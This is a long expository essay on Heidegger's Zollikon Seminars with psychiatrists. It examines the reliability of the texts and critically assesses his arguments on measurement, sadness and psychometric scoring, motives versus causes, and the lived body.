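# Heidegger's Zollikon Seminars on measuring and modeling the human being

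## The seminars, their text and the ideas they assume

The Zollikon Seminars were classes that the German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), author of *Being and Time* (1927), taught to psychiatrists and medical students near Zurich between 1959 and 1969. The Swiss psychiatrist Medard Boss (1903–1990) hosted him, and the seminars are named after Zollikon, the community on Lake Zurich where Boss lived. Heidegger wanted to persuade scientifically trained doctors that the basic concepts of natural science are not enough to understand a human being.

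### From a letter to a seminar

In his preface to Heidegger's *Zollikon Seminars* (2001), Boss describes how he came to know Heidegger. During the Second World War he was battalion doctor to a Swiss mountain troop. The soldiers were healthy country people and he had three assistants, so he had almost nothing to do. Out of boredom he began to wonder what time was. A newspaper item led him to *Being and Time*, which he kept going back to although he understood almost nothing of it. In 1947 he wrote to Heidegger asking for help, and Heidegger answered by return mail. They met in the summer of 1949 at Heidegger's mountain hut in Todtnauberg, and Boss eventually had 256 letters from him. Heidegger later admitted he had hoped that, through a doctor, his thinking might reach beyond philosophers and help people in need.

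Heidegger belonged to the Nazi Party from 1933 to 1945. Boss writes in the preface that his postwar enquiries with the French occupation authorities and the University of Freiburg convinced him that Heidegger had made some brief, unworldly misjudgments but had deliberately harmed no one. Later scholarship contradicts this defence. In June 1933 Heidegger wrote, under no compulsion, a damning report that helped force the Jewish philosopher Richard Hönigswald into retirement. Heidegger's private notebooks, published since 2014, have given scholars further evidence against the claim that his involvement was brief and naive.

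According to Boss, the seminars opened on 8 September 1959 with a lecture at the Burghölzli, the psychiatric clinic of the University of Zurich. He thought the newly renovated auditorium was too technological for Heidegger's kind of thinking and moved the next seminar to his own house. The Collected Works edition, Heidegger's *Zollikoner Seminare* (2018), gives different dates. It contains notes for Burghölzli seminars in November 1959 and on 3 February 1960, followed by a list of participants in a Zollikon seminar on 5 February. Either the September lecture was a separate event or Boss remembered a shortened version of events.

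Heidegger came two or three times a semester and taught for three hours on two evenings a week, after a full day's preparation for each. Between fifty and seventy people attended. According to the London psychotherapist Stadlen (2005), in *'Medical Daseinsanalysis'*, nearly all were doctors or students of psychiatry, because Boss turned away other professionals apart from a few philosophers. Stadlen also reports, on the word of Boss's associate Gion Condrau, that Boss forbade participants to question Heidegger about his Nazism.

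The evenings were difficult. Boss describes long silences, and guests who seemed shocked or even outraged that anyone would ask such questions. He writes that it was as if a man from Mars were trying to communicate with earth-dwellers. On 6 July 1964, Heidegger asked whether the table in front of him was the same one as at the last meeting, and a participant replied that somebody must have exchanged it. Three days later, Heidegger told the group that the previous session had been rather a failure, and blamed the difficulty of the subject.

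### What kind of text it is

Hardly any record exists of the first four years. Students tried to keep protocols (minutes of the sessions) without success, and Boss then took over, so the continuous text starts in January 1964. Boss claims to have recorded Heidegger's every word, but he also says that he dictated a "short protocol" into a tape recorder after the seminar. His secretary typed it up, Heidegger corrected it in Freiburg, sometimes adding long passages, and Boss gave copies to the participants. The protocols are therefore good evidence of what Heidegger was willing to endorse, but weaker evidence of what he said in the sessions. Only the sessions of 6 and 9 July 1964 come from a verbatim transcript, made by Erna Hoch, who told Stadlen about it (*Heidegger's Zollikon Seminars*, 2003).

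The second part of the book, the conversations of 1961 to 1972, needs more caution. Boss took these down in shorthand, admits that he caught only a fraction, and mentions no correction by Heidegger. Stadlen noticed that several remarks on dreaming dated 2 March 1972 had already appeared in Boss's own dream book of 1953, including the point that dreaming and waking don't differ in the way that foxes and eagles do. He suspects that Boss felt free to attribute the remarks to Heidegger because Heidegger had long agreed with them. Even on this charitable reading, a line from the conversations may be Boss's. A few pages in this part are safer because Heidegger wrote them out himself, among them those of 8 March 1965 and 27 September 1968. The letters in the third part are also Heidegger's own words, but Boss chose the excerpts and drew on fewer than half of the 256 letters. The philosopher Dahlstrom,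 in a review of *Zollikon Seminars*, finds the conversations often more pointed and concrete than the protocols, which makes them the most quotable part of the book even though their wording is the least reliably Heidegger's.

The Frankfurt publisher Klostermann published Boss's German edition in 1987. Franz Mayr and Richard Askay, of the University of Portland, translated it for the English edition of 2001. Dahlstrom calls the translation "quite good", while Stadlen lists dozens of errors and advises anyone who wants to quote it to check the German first. On page 5, for instance, the translators use "drives" for a word that means "strivings", which makes Freud sound more mechanical than he was. Dahlstrom also points out that on page 74 they put "being" where Heidegger wrote "beings", which blurs the distinction he insisted on most. Readers can rely on the English for the general line of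 an argument, but they need the German for any claim that depends on a single word.

Volume 89 of the Collected Works is a different book. The Klostermann catalogue (2021) lists it under 2017, with 880 pages, though the volume itself is dated 2018. Sources differ on who edited it. The website Hyperlogos, in *GA89 (278-281)*, lists both Claudius Strube and Peter Trawny. Before publication, Stadlen argued in *On the new edition of Heidegger's Zollikoner Seminare* that the credit belonged to Friedrich-Wilhelm von Herrmann, who, according to Stadlen, had found the new material and prepared the edition. The title page and the catalogue name Trawny, so he is formally the editor, but it remains unclear how much of the work von Herrmann did.

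The volume adds more than 600 pages of Heidegger's own preparatory notes, including several groups on cybernetics (the science of control and communication in animals and machines) and on measurability. The protocols follow, beginning with talks in Sicily in 1963. January 1964 has no protocol, but the volume includes Heidegger's notes for those two evenings, one of them under the heading "The table". The volume omits the letters and the conversations after 1963, so a reader still needs Boss's edition. In both editions the last seminar is the one held on 18 and 21 March 1969. From 1970 Boss, as a doctor, thought the seminars too great a strain for Heidegger.

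### Dasein, and a table in the room

The text of 8 September 1959, barely a page in Heidegger's hand accompanying a drawing, contains the thesis that the later sessions take for granted. On page 4 Heidegger tells the doctors to abandon every "capsule-like" idea of a psyche, subject, person, ego or consciousness. On the capsule view, a human being is a thing among other things, with a private interior where pictures of the outside world arrive. Heidegger replaces this with Dasein, an ordinary German word for existence that literally means "being there". He reserves it for the human way of being, which he understands as an openness to which things matter rather than an object with a mind inside. The "there" is the domain that Dasein holds open, in which things can show up as significant, rather than a spot near an observer. He also calls this basic structure being-in-the-world, since on his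 account a person is always already involved with things and other people and never has to reach them from inside a private mind.

He approached the same idea more slowly on 24 and 28 January 1964, starting from Immanuel Kant's remark that being is "not a real predicate". "Real" here comes from the Latin *res*, thing, and a real predicate describes what a thing is. The table in Boss's room is round, hard and heavy, whether it exists or somebody merely imagines it. Its existence is not one of these predicates, and you would not find it by breaking the table into its smallest parts. Yet everyone in the room would know that the table *is*.

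On pages 6 and 7, Heidegger uses this to distinguish two kinds of phenomena. A phenomenon, for him, is what shows itself, taken as it shows itself before any explanation. The table is an ontic phenomenon, a particular thing that people can perceive. That the table exists is an ontological phenomenon. Nobody perceives this with the senses, but everyone who talks about the table has it in view. More generally, ontic statements concern particular things, and ontological statements concern what it is for things of that kind to be. Heidegger adds that the ontological comes first in the order of being, because we must have taken in that something is present before we can perceive it as a particular table. It comes second in the order of thinking, which is why it is easy to miss. Nobody can prove it, either. Heidegger distinguishes supposing something in order to explain, as Freud supposed strivings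 behind slips of the tongue, from accepting what shows itself, and he holds that every supposition rests on some acceptance.

A logician might reply that there is nothing here to "see". On the analysis that Gottlob Frege published in 1884, to say that tables exist is to say that the number of tables is not zero. This explains why existence is not among the table's properties without requiring a second kind of evidence. But Frege's account treats the existence of tables and of people alike, and Heidegger objects to this. As Dahlstrom puts it, he is challenging the assumption that "being" means fundamentally the same thing whether the subject is photons, a cockroach or a human life. Kant's remark shows that existing is not one of the table's qualities, but it doesn't settle whether a person exists in a different way than a table does.

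Heidegger uses one of his listeners as an example, a Dr. R., who was sitting on the sofa. The table, he says on page 8, is only in its own place. Dr. R. is on the sofa and at the same time at the table, since otherwise he could not see it. The space between them lets the table appear. Somebody could block the view with a wall, but only because the space was already open for building one. People and tables are therefore in the room in different senses. The table takes up a position there, while Dr. R. reaches out into the room by being involved with the things in it.

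An obvious objection is that Dr. R. sees the table because light travels from it to his eyes, and that "at the table" is a figure of speech for this. Heidegger can accept the optics. According to the synopsis in the English edition, he said in the Sicilian conversations of 1963 that physiology is a necessary but insufficient condition for the way human beings relate to one another, and he could say the same of light and retinas. Dr. R. cannot see anything without them, but a description of them does not yet mention a table, something for putting cups on, that is there for somebody. This reply works as a point about description, but neither it nor the example of the sofa by itself shows that a longer physical account that included Dr. R.'s brain and his past experience with furniture would have to leave the table out.

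### The analytic of Dasein and Daseinsanalysis

The book uses two similar terms. The analytic of Dasein is Heidegger's philosophical account of the structure of human existence, and it is ontological. Daseinsanalysis is the psychiatric and therapeutic practice that Boss built on that account, and it is ontic, because it deals with particular people. Heidegger discussed the difference on 23 and 26 November 1965 (pages 112 to 132), beginning with the word "analysis". A participant explained that Freud had meant tracing symptoms back to their origin, on the model of chemistry. Heidegger answered that this would mean breaking a whole into elements to explain it causally, and that not every tracing back has to be of that kind. He had borrowed his own word, "analytic", from Kant. Stadlen shows that the English translation obscures this exchange by using "reduction" for both kinds of tracing back.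 Heidegger is also an unreliable guide to Freud. He claimed that Freud had nowhere explained his choice of the word "analysis", but Stadlen cites the passage where Freud did explain it and warned that the comparison with chemistry was only one among several.

A case Heidegger discussed on 21 January 1965 shows how the two levels fit together. He read the group a report, published by the psychiatrist Franz Fischer in 1930, about a young schizophrenic man who would contemplate the hand of a wall clock, and for whom the clock jumped about "with many hands". Describing how the man relates to the clock, in the man's own terms, is work for Daseinsanalysis, while asking what it is for anybody to have time is work for the analytic. In Heidegger's view, the practice needs the philosophy because a disturbance can only be understood against what it disturbs. Here that is the time people ordinarily live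 by, which is always time for something and not a row of identical empty moments (p. 43).

The psychiatrist Ludwig Binswanger had built a Daseinsanalysis of his own on *Being and Time* before Boss did, and Heidegger's irritation with him rests on the same distinction. Binswanger found Heidegger's central notion of "care" dismal and proposed to supplement it with love. But Heidegger used "care" for the structure that allows anything to concern a person at all, not for a mood, so a lover exhibits it as fully as a worrier does. Binswanger's proposal treats love, an ontic attitude, as if it were on the same level as care, an ontological structure. Heidegger's criticism is fair, but the misreading was predictable because he had chosen an everyday German word for worry.

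Stadlen thinks two of Boss and Heidegger's aims contradict each other. They wanted to free psychoanalysis from natural science, but they also wanted Daseinsanalysis to remain a part of medicine. These aims conflict only if medicine has to be a natural science. In the text he wrote out on 27 September 1968, Heidegger assumed that it does not. He took medicine to be an ontic science, but one that can understand the healthy and the sick as Dasein instead of as rational animals.

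## What measuring assumes, and why sadness escapes it

If medicine does not have to be a natural science, as Heidegger assumed, he owed the doctors an account of what natural science misses in their patients. His account turns on measurement. He built it up in pieces between January 1964 and July 1965 and never set it out in order, but Heidegger's argument comes to six steps:

1. Every scientific supposition rests on something that people have simply accepted (January 1964, pp. 5–7).
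2. Galileo and Newton accepted a uniform space and a uniform time, and kept only what they could measure in them (November 1964, pp. 25–31).
3. To measure is to compare a thing with a chosen unit and count (July 1965, pp. 99–100 and 104).
4. Measurability belongs to a thing as an object for somebody, so it belongs neither to the thing alone nor to the measurer alone (July 1965, pp. 98–99).
5. The purpose of measuring is to calculate in advance what nature will do, and so to control it (July 1965, pp. 104–105).
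6. Whoever adopts this method has therefore decided, before doing any research, what may count as real (July 1965, pp. 105–107).

### From a falling apple to Descartes's rules

In January 1964 Heidegger quoted the physicist Max Planck's saying that only the measurable is real, and asked why sorrow should not be real as well (p. 7). No measurement could show that only the measurable is real. A physicist who believes it has accepted it without proof, much as everyone in Boss's living room accepted that there was a table. Heidegger sees no fault in this, citing Aristotle's remark that only the uneducated demand a proof of everything, but he objects that scientists forget they have accepted anything. The saying represents Planck badly, though, because he had argued against the physicist Ernst Mach that physics aims at a real world behind the measurements.

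Heidegger says that physics starts from suppositions, which mark out in advance what physicists will treat as nature (p. 30). He distinguishes them from the premises of an inference. When an apple falls, he says, Galileo is interested only in the measurable distance of the fall, not in the apple or the tree (p. 28). (The apple comes from a story about Newton, and Galileo rolled balls down slopes, but the argument does not depend on this.) By Galileo's law, the distance grows with the square of the time, so if we ignore the air, anything dropped from rest falls about 5 metres in one second and 20 metres in two. The law makes sense only if a metre near the branch is the same as a metre near the ground, and if the next second lasts as long as the first. Aristotle's physics had no such uniform space, because each body moved towards a place of its own (p. 19). Newton's law of inertia supposes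 even more. It covers "every body", although no one has observed every body, or even one body moving in a straight line with no force acting on it (pp. 31 and 123).

He also claims that no one can experiment with these assumptions (p. 28), and that an experiment shows only that the results agree with the theory (p. 27). Both claims are too strong. Results can disagree with a theory, and in November 1965 he granted that physicists then modify it (p. 127). Physicists have even revised the assumption that space and time are uniform. In Einstein's theory of 1915, the geometry of space and time varies with the matter in it, and observations in 1919 of starlight bending near the sun supported the theory. Physicists went on measuring without that assumption, so Heidegger was wrong to say, as Boss recorded in July 1967, that measurability presupposes a homogeneous space and time (p. 213). The more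 modest claim that every measurement relies on something it does not test still holds.

On 6 July 1965, Heidegger spent so long on measuring a table that two days later he admitted the doctors were probably astonished (p. 101). Suppose the tabletop is 120 cm across and you have a 30 cm ruler. You lay the ruler against one edge, mark where it ends, start again from the mark, and count four lengths. If the tabletop were 130 cm across, a third of a ruler would be left over and you would need a smaller unit. Someone who looks at the table and guesses "a bit over a metre" has compared without counting, so for Heidegger this is an estimate (pp. 100 and 104). The count is meaningful only if the ruler keeps its length as you move it and lengths add up, so that two 60 cm boards laid end to end make 120 cm.

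Heidegger thinks measurability is partly in the table, because you couldn't measure the table if it were not extended. But when we call it measurable, we are also saying something about what a person can do with it. He concludes that measurability belongs to the table as an object (p. 98). He uses "objectivity" for the way a thing is present when a subject represents it as an object, and he thinks the Greeks, who took things as present of themselves, had no such notion (p. 99). A cabinetmaker needs the measurements to build a table, but you can't tell from them that it is a table, a thing for people to use.

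Heidegger's contrast between being measurable and being brown or hard is weak. Hardness also involves what people can do, since a hard thing resists when somebody scratches or presses it. And a table could be measurable without anyone representing it as an object, just as sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. For the rest of his argument, he needs only the cabinetmaker's case, where a complete list of dimensions leaves out what the thing is for.

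On 8 July 1965 Heidegger told the group that measurability means calculability, and that calculability means being able to predict. Scientists, he said, want to know how they can count on nature's processes (pp. 104–105). He traced this to René Descartes, who wrote in 1637 that science should make us masters and possessors of nature. Descartes had laid the groundwork in his earlier *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*. There he wrote that we should attend only to objects we can know with certainty (Rule 2) and accept only what we can clearly see or certainly deduce (Rule 3), and that the search for truth needs a method (Rule 4). Heidegger reads the three rules together as deciding what a science of nature can be about, though each on its own sounds like advice on careful work.

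Heidegger left out that Descartes, in the passage about mastering nature, wants this mastery above all for the sake of health, which Heidegger's audience might have liked to hear. Measuring also doesn't always serve control, since astronomers measure the distances of stars that nobody can move. Prediction is a better candidate for the common purpose of measuring than domination.

In the last step, Heidegger uses "method" to mean the prior decision about what can count as an object of research, and not only a research procedure (pp. 106 and 128). He quotes Friedrich Nietzsche's note of 1888 that the nineteenth century saw the victory of scientific method over science. Whatever lacks mathematically determinable objectivity is then counted as uncertain, hence untrue, hence unreal (p. 107). This inference is too quick. A grocer who weighs apples does not deny that they have a taste, and a physicist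 can leave sorrow out of physics without denying that it exists. Descartes is a counterexample, because in the *Meditations* he knows his own mind best, although it has no extension and so cannot be measured with a ruler. His method fixes what counts as real in bodies. The conclusion that nothing else is real also requires Planck's slogan, and the question is whether doctors accept it.

### Hegglin's principle

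On 11 May 1965 Heidegger read the seminar group part of a lecture that the internist R. Hegglin had given to the Swiss Psychosomatic Association. (Stadlen points out that the English edition marks the extract so poorly that readers have to work out where Hegglin stops and Heidegger resumes on pages 77 and 78.) Hegglin wanted to know which emotional tensions lead to which illnesses, for instance by narrowing the small blood vessels and raising the blood pressure. To do this he needed to distinguish psyche (the mental) from soma (the bodily), and he offered a "simple principle". Psychic phenomena, he said, "cannot be weighed and measured, but only felt intuitively", whereas everything somatic can in some way be captured in numbers. By this principle, sadness cannot be measured, though the tears it produces can.

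Heidegger first replies that this principle is a philosophical claim, not a medical finding (p. 79), and that no measurement could establish it. As he said in July, scientific distinctions are always between one measured amount and another, so a scientist who separates the measurable from the unmeasurable is no longer doing science (pp. 97–98). Hegglin distinguishes psyche from soma by how we access them, but we presumably access them differently because they are different kinds of thing, and he was supposed to explain what those kinds are. Something can also be accessible only to intuition without being psychic. A chemist can analyse the paint on one of Cézanne's pictures of Mont Sainte-Victoire, but you have to look at the picture to grasp it as a work of art, and it is not a state of anyone's mind. Lagos Berríos (2022), in *Heidegger and His Dialogues with Psychiatry*, also discusses the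 split between psyche and soma together with the problem of method.

This reply succeeds, and Stadlen calls the analysis of the lecture exemplary. But Heidegger goes on to say that a scientific proof of any connection between psyche and soma is "completely impossible", because scientists would have to measure both and can measure only one (p. 80). That does not follow, because researchers could compare the blood pressure of a hundred recently widowed people with that of a hundred similar people whose spouses are alive. They would have to recognise who is bereaved, but they would not have to measure anyone's grief. Hegglin had asked only for evidence that would satisfy someone trained in natural science, and such a comparison might provide it.

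Heidegger's second and more famous reply is that anyone who tries to measure tears measures at most a fluid and its drops (p. 81). One cannot even begin to measure sadness itself, because approaching it with a measure already misses what it is. We do speak of deep sadness, or of being a bit sad, but he says that "a bit" describes the quality of the mood, not a small amount. He compares this to the depth of a room as you experience it. If you walk to the window, the depth moves with you, and you can measure only the distance between two bodies (p. 82). One can, however, show how sadness affects a person and changes his relation to himself and to the world.

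The remark about tears is less damaging to Hegglin than it sounds. In one sense, whoever measures the fluid has measured the tears, just as whoever weighs Cézanne's canvas has weighed the painting. The volume doesn't show whether the person was grieving or chopping onions, but Hegglin never said it would, and he agreed that nobody can measure sadness. He sees the lack of a measure as an awkward gap in the evidence, while Heidegger thinks the demand for one is a mistake about what sadness is. So far Heidegger has only asserted this. The example of the table suggests how one might argue for it, since a ruler works because lengths add up, and it is hard to say what adding one sadness to another would mean.

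### Two patients who score 12

Clinicians now routinely give low mood a numerical score. The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire published in 2001, long after Heidegger's death, is a fair test of his argument. Patients rate how often nine problems have bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. Here are two invented patients.

| Problem | First patient | Second patient |
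|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure | 3 | 0 |
| Feeling down or hopeless | 3 | 0 |
| Trouble sleeping | 0 | 3 |
| Tiredness | 0 | 3 |
| Poor appetite or overeating | 0 | 3 |
| Feeling like a failure | 3 | 0 |
| Trouble concentrating | 0 | 3 |
| Moving slowly or restlessly | 0 | 0 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **12** |

Both patients score 12 but have no complaint in common. The first needs help urgently. The second does not report feeling sad and may have a new baby. There are 262,144 ways to fill in the form, and 27,876 of them add up to 12. The units on a ruler are interchangeable, but a point for poor sleep and a point for thoughts of death are not. No one has shown that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 2 to 3.

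A specialist in psychometrics, the theory of psychological tests, would not be alarmed by this. The total only has to rank patients usefully and help predict who needs treatment and who is recovering. It need not capture the whole of anyone's sadness. A competent clinician also reads the separate answers, especially the last one, and the PHQ-9's diagnostic rule requires low mood or loss of interest, which would distinguish these two patients. Heidegger's examples do not refute this defence, because if I can say that I am sadder today than I was yesterday, my sadness can be ranked even if it has no unit of measurement.

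The Australian psychologist Joel Michell (1997) argued in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* that psychologists had gone straight to constructing procedures to estimate attributes without first showing that those attributes are quantities at all. Michell (2000), in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, added that no one had ever critically tested whether psychological attributes are quantities, and that psychometricians had avoided the issue by adopting an unusual definition of measurement. By 2012, in a passage that Marks quotes in *Psychology as a Natural Science*, he thought it most plausible that these attributes are "merely ordinal", so that people have more or less of them but the differences have no common unit.

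Michell's test, additive conjoint measurement, needs only comparisons. Suppose people's sadness depends on their loss (A, B or C) and their living situation (1, 2 or 3), and the two contributions add up. If people with loss A in situation 2 (A2) are at least as sad as those in B1, and those in B3 are at least as sad as those in C2, then those in A3 must be at least as sad as those in C1, because B and 2 cancel out when the two comparisons are added. If the comparisons break this pattern, sadness is not a sum of the two contributions.

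Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, replied that Michell's criticism applies to classical test theory but is largely irrelevant to item response theory. In item response models, a person's standing on the attribute determines only the probability of each answer, which allows for error. In the simplest model, the probability of a "yes" is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)), where θ is the person's level and b the severity of the question. Someone whose level equals the severity says yes half the time, and someone one unit above it says yes 73 per cent of the time. Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, answered that he had accused psychometricians, not their models. His reply has some merit, since the model treats θ as a number on a line from the start. A psychologist who uses it has supposed a quantity, in the sense of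 Heidegger's first step, and may or may not go on to test that assumption.

Michell and Heidegger reach similar conclusions for opposite reasons. Michell thinks evidence could settle either way whether sadness is a quantity. Physics offers a precedent, since early instruments could only rank things as warmer or colder, and temperature was shown to be a quantity only later. Heidegger thinks the meaning of sadness settles the question in advance. Michell has the stronger position here, because Heidegger never shows that anyone who scores a mood must misunderstand it. But Heidegger is right that the decision to measure something involves assumptions about it, that a total score can leave out what matters most to the patient, and that sorrow would be no less real if it failed Michell's test.

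### The charge of hostility to science

By November 1965 Boss had relayed three objections from critics, who said that Daseinsanalysis was against science, objectivity and concepts (p. 113). One participant said that Boss wanted to banish natural-scientific thinking from psychology, "whereas we want to remain natural scientists" (p. 123).

Heidegger treated the three objections as one, because there is no science without objects and concepts, and answered that the critics had taken "science" to mean natural science (p. 126). Physicists use "object" to mean something set up for calculation, but tools are objects too, and in the widest sense so is anything we can talk about. Refusing to treat patients as objects of physics therefore does not mean giving up objectivity altogether. When we compare a linden with an oak as trees, we already have some grasp of what a tree is, before we form the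 concept by comparing (p. 130). Some matters, such as identity, cannot be defined and can only be pointed out. His main answer was that a science is rigorous when its way of inquiring suits its subject, and that rigour means exactness only where the subject can be calculated. Measuring what cannot be calculated is therefore a failure of rigour (p. 132). He said his reservations were "only about the absolute claims of natural science" (p. 123).

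This position is reasonable, but it may not fit everything he had told the same people before. Some of the harsh remarks do fit. When he called science "the new religion" in July 1964 (p. 18), he was describing the opinion that science alone provides objective truth. Dahlstrom notes that the philosopher Paul Feyerabend later said the same. Heidegger's warning that science might lead to the self-destruction of the human being (p. 94) is about science "left to itself", and he acknowledged that medicine owed many effective treatments to scientific research (p. 27).

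Other remarks do not fit the moderate answer Heidegger gave in November. On 8 July 1965 he called the method of modern science "the greatest assault of the human being on nature" and spoke of a "dictatorship of the mind" (p. 107). He also said that science is dogmatic everywhere, to an almost unbelievable degree (p. 103). Later the same evening he assured the doctors that he was not rejecting science as such (p. 110). But if the method itself is the assault, then physics is at fault even when physicists keep to physics and do not claim to be the only authority, and Heidegger cannot consistently give the moderate answer. The arguments about the table, the tears and Hegglin's principle support only that answer. A doctor who accepts it can keep using the PHQ-9, provided that she reads the nine answers and then asks the patient what has happened.

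## Causes, motives and the lived body

A patient may tell her doctor that she stopped going out because her husband died, or that she cannot sleep because the people upstairs are noisy. Heidegger thought that "because" can mean two different things here, and that psychology confuses them. He explained the difference on 9 July 1964, in a session that was transcribed verbatim.

### The man at the window

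Heidegger's example of a cause is the sun warming a stone. If we say "When the sun shines, the stone gets warm", we report only that one thing follows another, but if we say "because", we claim that the warmth has to follow. Kant had used the same example in 1783, and Heidegger quotes his principle that whatever happens follows upon something else "according to a rule" (p. 18). Heidegger stresses "upon" and says we know that the warmth follows the sunshine, but not how the warmth comes out of the sunshine. A physicist would answer that sunlight makes the molecules in the stone move faster. Heidegger could reply that this only adds more sequences and rules on a smaller scale.

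Heidegger illustrates motive with a man who shuts a window because it is noisy outside. The participants found motives hard to define. One suggested the hunger of a girl who steals milk because her mother gave her too little as a child, then conceded that this was a cause. For Heidegger, a motive is a ground that addresses someone who understands it, without compelling him (pp. 21–22). The man wants quiet, but no rule makes him get up. Noise can be a motive for him only if he lives in a familiar world where it can be a nuisance (p. 23), for instance because he is trying to read. He hears it as a disturbance from the start, without first hearing a neutral sound and working out that it will bother him.

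A participant objected that somebody could build a machine to close windows when it is noisy outside. Heidegger agreed and said the noise would then be the cause. He asked, "Does the machine hear the noise as noise?" and added that the machine could not decide anything (p. 22).

The window ends up shut in both cases, so the difference must lie in how the man and the machine take in the noise. In his short reply, Heidegger assumes that hearing noise as noise means hearing it as a disturbance, and that no machine can do this. He also assumes that if something causes a movement, it cannot also be a motive for it. He had given some support for his view of hearing, but that evening he did not argue that machines cannot hear this way or that a cause cannot also be a motive.

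### Can a motive be a cause?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson had denied this gulf a year earlier, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). He argued that a reason consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and that it explains an action by causing it. Suppose the man at the window wants quiet but is also cold, and knows that shutting the window would help with both. He has two good reasons to shut it, but he may have shut it only because of the noise. Davidson would explain this by saying that only the wish for quiet caused him to get up. Heidegger cannot say that only the noise addressed the man, because he felt the cold and understood it just as well.

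Davidson also answers the point about rules. He agrees that no strict law connects wanting quiet with shutting windows. But when one event causes another, a law only has to cover them under some description. If a newspaper reports a hurricane on page 5 and a catastrophe on page 13, the hurricane may have caused the catastrophe, although no law connects events reported on page 5 with events reported on page 13. In the same way, a law might cover the man's wish and his movement when a scientist describes them in physical terms.

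In a conversation of July 1965, Heidegger criticised the physician Thure von Uexküll for treating a motive as a cause that produces everything. He said it makes no sense to suppose that the motive is there first and somebody is then added to it (p. 200). This is a good objection to anyone who thinks of motives as pushes, but it does not affect Davidson, because the wants and beliefs in his account already belong to somebody and show what that person saw in the action.

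Heidegger's best answer comes from a problem that Davidson himself raised in 1973. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and his belief caused the movement, but he did not let go for that reason, or act at all. A reason therefore has to cause an action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of saying what the right way is. Heidegger at least offers a suggestion when he says that a person must understand a motive as a motive in order to follow it (p. 200). The man who wants quiet may turn back halfway across the room if the drilling outside stops, or shut a second window if it goes on. The climber, by contrast, isn't following a motive when his grip loosens. Davidson could still say that following a motive is a special kind of causal process, so Heidegger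 should have claimed only that a motive is more than a cause.

The participant's machine raises a different problem. Functionalists define a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. They would admit that a microphone and a motor set to react at 70 decibels do not hear noise as noise, because the machine would also close the window on a neighbour calling for help. But engineers could improve the machine so that it tells a drill from a cry for help, tolerates some noise on hot days and reopens the window when the street is quiet. Functionalists would say that at some point it does hear noise as noise, because hearing it that way is only a matter of filling such a role. Heidegger makes their argument easier, since his account of a familiar world in which noise fits or does not fit sounds like a description of a role.

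Heidegger could reply that the machine shuts the window because its owner minds the noise, and that nothing goes badly for the machine if the window stays open. But Dasein is a being whose own existence is at issue for it (p. 159), so noise can spoil what it is doing. I think this is the right distinction, but it does not show that nobody could build a machine with something at stake. To show that, Heidegger would have to argue that mattering to someone is not itself a role. In March 1966 he said only that a device for measuring sound waves cannot hear an air drill as an air drill (p. 142), which is true of sound meters but does not cover every possible machine.

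### A body that does not end at the fingertips

In May 1965 Heidegger tried to describe the difference between a window moved by a motor and a man who gets up and moves himself, using the two German words for body. *Körper* is the body as a physical thing, and it ends at the skin. *Leib* is the body as a person lives it. Heidegger says that when he points at the crossbar of the window, he does not end at his fingertips (p. 86). The limit of the *Leib* is the range of things a person is involved with, and it shifts whenever that involvement does (p. 87). The *Leib* is therefore not just a larger *Körper*. If his *Körper* swelled until it touched the window, it would still have a surface that somebody could locate.

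Heidegger turns the noun *Leib* (body) into a verb, *leiben*, translated as "bodying forth". It means the body's part in everything a person does, perceives or says. Someone who is "all ears" in a discussion may not notice his body at all, but he has to stay in his chair to listen like that (p. 96). When a participant said that the body is what is nearest to us in space, Heidegger answered that he would call it the most distant (pp. 83–84). *Heidegger's phenomenology of embodiment in the Zollikon Seminars* (Ciocan, 2015) explains this as a reversal of the view of Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher, for whom the body is the fixed "here" from which we judge what is near and far. For Heidegger, we start from what concerns us, so the friend you see across the street is closer to you than the pavement under your feet.

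On 14 May Heidegger picked up a watch and put it down again. The watch travelled along a measurable curve. His hand travelled too, but he says that the watch was moved whereas he moved himself. When Boss drives Heidegger's suitcases to the station, they are transported, but when Boss drives Heidegger there, he goes along (p. 88). Just then a Dr. K. passed his hand over his forehead. Heidegger says he noticed at once that Dr. K. was thinking about something difficult, rather than observing a hand changing its position. He calls both hand movements gestures.

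During the break, the participants objected that a gesture expresses something, and putting down a watch does not seem to. Heidegger replied that the word "expression" refers to a supposed cause behind the movement and leaves open what kind of movement it is (p. 89). By "gesture" he means any movement in which a person is dealing with something or someone. But if Dr. K. had a headache, Heidegger misread him, and that mistake is easier to explain if the movement was a sign. An example Heidegger gave three days earlier partly answers this objection. You can mistake rustling leaves for an animal only because you already know what it is for something to be alive (p. 75). This explains how a misreading is possible, but we may still read gestures as signs, too quickly to notice.

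Blushing is a stronger example. A face may be red from shame, from fever, or from coming into a warm hut after a cold night in the mountains. Measuring the circulation detects only the redness, but other people can usually tell from the situation which of the three it is (p. 81). Heidegger calls blushing a gesture too, because the person who blushes is relating to other people (p. 91). Someone can also blush alone at a memory, but other people are present in that memory. Charles Darwin had already written in 1872, in a book about the expression of the emotions, that we blush at the thought of what others think of us. Heidegger is right that nobody can describe shame without mentioning other people, but a blush can still be a sign of what the person feels.

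### Why the body is a problem of method

Heidegger asked the doctors whether blushing is somatic or psychic, and answered that it is neither, just as he had said of tears (p. 81). For the same reason he calls the problem of the body "primarily a problem of method" (p. 93). Anyone who sets out to measure has already chosen the *Körper*, and will find blood in the cheeks or a hand moving along a curve. This leaves out the shame and the thinking, which then look like a second thing inside the person, and the doctor has to ask how the two things are connected. More measurements will not remove this split if the method produced it.

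So far this is persuasive, but Heidegger adds that the problem of method in science is equivalent to the problem of the body. His evidence is that relativity theory takes account of the observer's position, and that measuring interferes with the particles physicists study (p. 93). Neither example supports his claim, because an observer in relativity theory is a frame of reference, which a clock on a satellite can provide, and an instrument can disturb a particle with nobody in the room.

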